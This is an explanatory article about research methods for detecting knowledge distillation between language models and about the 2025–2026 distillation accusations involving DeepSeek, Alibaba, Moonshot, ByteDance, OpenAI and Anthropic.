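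Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues collected the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' answers, such as a determiner followed by an adjective, a noun and a preposition. They trained a simple classifier to recognize each teacher from these patterns, then applied it to the students' text. It identified the correct teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Some figures differ between the paper's text and its table, but in both, grammar had no advantage over ordinary word sequences for general instructions, the task most like the requests in ArenaHard and ShareGPT.

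Rawat and colleagues obtained the best results for language models, but they needed more than answers. For each candidate teacher's answer y to a prompt x, their method calculates

score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

Here ℓ is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. S is the student and R is an earlier checkpoint from the same family. Suppose one candidate's text has a loss of 1.2 under the earlier checkpoint and 0.9 under the student, while another's has losses of 1.2 and 1.1. The first candidate scores 0.3 and the second 0.1, so the first is the more likely teacher. Unlike RSE, this comparison with the earlier checkpoint removes much of the similarity that the student had before the suspected distillation.

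They tested this on DeepSeek's six R1 students and on s1.1-32B, another model trained on R1's output. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven from ten candidates. Comparing short word sequences in the answers, without an earlier checkpoint, succeeded only 33% of the time. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples from a teacher were enough for the method to identify it.

The method failed completely when Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, without the reasoning that R1 writes first. OpenAI does not release o1's original reasoning, so o1 is hard to test as a candidate teacher. The RSE comparison of R1 with o1-preview has the same limitation, because the judge could not have seen o1-preview's original reasoning, which would be the most revealing text.

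Deciding whether a model had any teacher at all is also harder than choosing among candidates when one of them must be right. Rawat and colleagues decide this by checking whether the best candidate leads the second-best by more than a threshold. With the threshold that worked best on students they had trained themselves, their test was correct in 85.5% of those cases but only 53.6% of cases with the seven real-world models. Recalibrating the threshold on other students of R1 raised accuracy on those models to 92.9%. The threshold evidently has to be fitted to the teacher, so even an RSE cutoff chosen carefully for GPT-4o might not work for Claude.

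The controlled experiment closest to the suspicion about GPT-4o is the one with Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher, because neither model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In that experiment, the method always picked the right teacher from the four candidates, but it confirmed that distillation had taken place for only one student in seven. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* also tests whether distillation took place and reports large gains over earlier methods, but its experiments cover image classifiers and image generators, not language models.

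Rawat and colleagues also examined R1, using an older DeepSeek model as the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidates. A second test, based on o1's unusually frequent use of special characters, also pointed to o1. This evidence is more specific than R1's high similarity score, and it is in some tension with DeepSeek's statement that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. But the researchers call these results preliminary, and one of them works at OpenAI. When they applied the method to OpenAI's own open model GPT-OSS-120B, using the much older GPT-2 XL in place of an earlier checkpoint, the top-ranked candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. They consider that result highly uncertain because GPT-2 XL is a poor match.

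## How the ranking was reported and used

Lee and colleagues posted their paper on 22 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek released R1 and about a week before OpenAI first said publicly that it suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, R1 drew enormous attention mostly because its developer, a little-known firm of modest size, claimed performance close to that of the most famous AI companies' chatbots.

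虎嗅's *反蒸馏* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a rumor in the Chinese industry that DeepSeek had trained on the output of leading American models, but stresses that nobody ever confirmed it. Some ByteDance researchers proposed using this method to improve their own model's reasoning, but the company's leadership did not support them. The ranking, which put DeepSeek-V3 near the top and ByteDance's Doubao near the bottom, was therefore relevant to a dispute already under way.

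The authors tried to keep their work out of such disputes. Their notice in the first version mentioned companies and nations. The third version, from February 2025, more broadly forbids using the research for "competition and attacks between any entities". Read literally, that would bar a company from quoting the ranking against a rival, or a policy institute from quoting it against another country's industry, though a notice cannot stop anyone from citing a public paper.

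### The Jamestown Foundation's reading

In August 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which relies on the paper. Cheung writes that a study from China itself "has shown that Chinese models have been distilled from Western ones". Lee and colleagues are more cautious. They describe the many identity contradictions from GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 as "potentially indicating" a higher degree of distillation, and concede that their methods can only compare models with one another.

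Cheung quotes one answer in which Qwen-Max called itself Claude and another in which DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. The Qwen-Max answers are the best evidence in the paper, although they don't show how Claude's text reached Alibaba. The DeepSeek-V3 quotation is much weaker evidence by itself, because most of that model's false claims to be GPT or Claude probably followed prompts that contained an identity keyword. Cheung mentions neither this problem nor DeepSeek's explanation that its web data contained OpenAI models' answers.

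Cheung also presents the experiment as a test of Chinese models and gives no scores for American ones. Lee and colleagues did test American models, and some of their results fit poorly with Cheung's argument. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B falsely claimed to be a GPT or Claude model more often than Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V3 did. Microsoft's Phi-4 resembled GPT-4o about as closely as GLM-4-Plus did. Doubao, which is Chinese, had almost no identity hits. The same traces therefore appear in American models and not in every Chinese one, though this doesn't rule out distillation in Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V3.

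According to 虎嗅, developers found in May 2026 that the reverse also happens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes identifying itself as Alibaba's Qwen when asked in Chinese. Several independent tests reportedly reproduced the answer without any hidden instructions to the model.

Cheung concedes that "these particular instances of distillation may not all have been adversarial", where adversarial distillation means large-scale copying that breaks the teacher's terms of use. Cheung still assumes that the instances were distillation. Later in the article, Cheung describes the paper's finding as something the study "exposed" and uses it to link Western models to Chinese surveillance systems. Cheung argues that engineers who distill a Chinese model for use in street cameras may be building on a model that was itself partly distilled from a Western one. That is possible, but Lee and colleagues'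 scores are weak evidence for it.

Cheung also claims that the paper corroborates a statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's text, and it sometimes survives in another model trained on that text. The paper's results are compatible with Bessent's statement but can't confirm it, because Lee and colleagues did not look for watermarks.

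Some of the other papers in Cheung's article are stronger evidence, because their authors say which teacher model they used. In one, members of a Chinese military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarize computer code. Papers like this are direct evidence that Chinese researchers, including military ones, have distilled Western models, but they don't show what Alibaba or DeepSeek did to build a commercial chatbot.

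### Accusations based on account records

The accusations that American companies made in 2026 rest on evidence of how accounts used the teacher model, whereas Lee and colleagues studied the answers of the suspected student. A company that sells access to a model can see which accounts send requests, how many they send and what they ask for. Its investigators can look for groups of accounts that behave as if one organization controlled them.

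虎嗅 reports that in mid-February 2026 OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of evading OpenAI's safeguards to distill GPT models. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A report by Deutsche Welle's Chinese service (德国之声), *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*, puts Moonshot's share at more than 3.4 million. Anthropic said that hundreds of fake accounts had targeted Claude's abilities in areas such as reasoning, programming, data analysis and the use of software tools.

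In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic made a larger accusation, that Alibaba's Qwen team had used about 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges in 44 days. According to *大模型“蒸馏”，行规与剽窃的边界在哪里* (2026), an opinion column on the Chinese financial news site Caixin (财新网), Anthropic called this the largest distillation attack to date and said its targets included software engineering, long texts and reasoning for AI agents.

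These numbers work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could send that many requests, so the volume from a typical account would not have revealed the campaign. The case depends on how Anthropic connected the accounts to one another and to Alibaba. The total is large enough for training. Stanford's researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and the alleged campaign would have collected more than 500 times as many.

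Account records can help establish whether someone deliberately collected a teacher's output, which Lee and colleagues' tests can't do. A model might pick up Claude's name from web pages without anyone intending it, but opening 25,000 fake accounts has to be deliberate. Records of requests don't show what happened to the answers, however, so to establish distillation an investigator would also have to show that the company trained a model on them.

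虎嗅's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a September commentary that calls the founders of China's AI companies politically foolish, makes a related objection. It argues that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking contract terms, creating fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests to Claude. Forwarding affects how the totals should be interpreted, because if a company's chatbot passed a customer's question to Claude and displayed the reply, Anthropic would record an exchange even if nobody used the reply for training. The company could also display the reply and keep it as training data.

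Outsiders also can't easily check the accusations, because Anthropic holds the account records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Lee and colleagues' evidence is weaker, but anyone can examine it because they released their code and data. Other providers could look for the same patterns in their own records, and may already be doing so. An article from Fudan University cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that they and Microsoft founded to work on safety. But those companies also compete with the accused companies.

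The US government made its own accusation on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 into its new model, Kimi K3. The dates count against this. 虎嗅 points out that Fable 5 became publicly available on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left about two weeks to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and prepare the release. Two American researchers, Lambert of the institute AI2 and Hancock of the Laude Institute, said publicly that the claim made no technical sense. Moonshot could still have distilled earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

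### Replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry responded the following Monday. According to Deutsche Welle, it said that the American accusations lacked a factual basis and applied double standards, and that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. It called the accusations "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures if Washington restricted Chinese companies. The claim about American companies may be true, since many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but it doesn't address whether Alibaba or Moonshot ran the accounts that Anthropic described.

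Alibaba replied in late June that it does not train its models on the output of proprietary AI models and that it respects intellectual property law. Its statement, as 虎嗅 reports it, does not address the accounts. DeepSeek's only public denial was to Nature's referees, and the other accused companies had not responded officially by 17 August.

Chinese commentators were divided over the accusations. The column in 财新网 argues that paying for access does not excuse a breach of contract, and that the AI industry could not survive if paying customers could distill models without limit. 虎嗅 is more sympathetic to the accused, noting that nobody called Stanford an attacker for making Alpaca with the same basic technique. The comparison is fair for the training method, but Stanford disclosed what it had done, and Anthropic's complaint is partly about concealment.

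### Why the 2026 records cannot confirm the 2024 result

The accusation against Alibaba does not show that Lee and colleagues were right about Qwen-Max. They tested a version from September 2024, and the campaign that Anthropic describes took place between April and June 2026, so it could only have affected later Qwen models.

Anthropic also says that the campaign targeted skills such as software engineering, whereas the suspicious answers from Qwen-Max were refusals and self-introductions in Claude's style. To support the paper's result, Anthropic would need records from before September 2024 that connect Alibaba to requests likely to produce that kind of text.

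The later accusation could still be weak evidence that Alibaba distilled Claude in 2024. A company willing to do so in 2026 may have been more likely to do so earlier, but companies change their practices. After R1 succeeded in January 2025, developers had a new reason to want other models' reasoning, as the proposal at ByteDance shows.

The overlap between the ranking and the list of accused companies is also weak evidence that the ranking predicted anything. Anthropic accused Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models Lee and colleagues rated as highly distilled. ByteDance's absence from 虎嗅's August account of the accusations also fits the ranking, but the absence of Zhipu AI does not, because its GLM-4-Plus was among the three models with the most identity hits. Moonshot and MiniMax had no models in the main comparison, which leaves very few companies to check. Anthropic's records also concern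 only Claude, whereas the main similarity test used GPT-4o.

### ByteDance's low score and its policy on distillation

ByteDance's history offers some support for Doubao's low score. Both 虎嗅 and *赌注十万亿*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), report that the company banned GPT-generated text from its training data in April 2023, well before Lee and colleagues tested Doubao. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that ByteDance would not distill other companies' models, and the company extended the ban to models with openly available weights.

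Zhu Wenjia, a leader of ByteDance's AI research group Seed, explained the policy on 3 December 2026. 邓 and 张 (2026) report in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that Zhu said adding a lot of good distilled data late in training makes it hard to tell whether the earlier pretraining was any good. The model improves quickly, but its developers don't know how the other company produced the data, so they learn little about producing it themselves. Lee and colleagues similarly warned that distillation gives latecomers less reason to explore new techniques.

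Earlier, in December 2023, The Verge had reported that ByteDance secretly used OpenAI's technology to develop its own model, and that employees had discussed "data desensitization" while knowing that the work broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account, though it said the company had used its service very little. A ByteDance spokesperson said the company had used GPT-generated data to annotate its model early in the project, but had removed it from the training data around the middle of 2023. 雷峰网 also quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese technology company as saying ByteDance distilled at first and later stopped.

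If ByteDance followed its 2023 rule, it probably trained Doubao on less GPT output than some competitors used, and the low score would reflect a real difference. But removing identifying details from a teacher's answers could also lower the identity score. Nothing in these reports shows that ByteDance removed such details when training the version of Doubao that Lee and colleagues tested.
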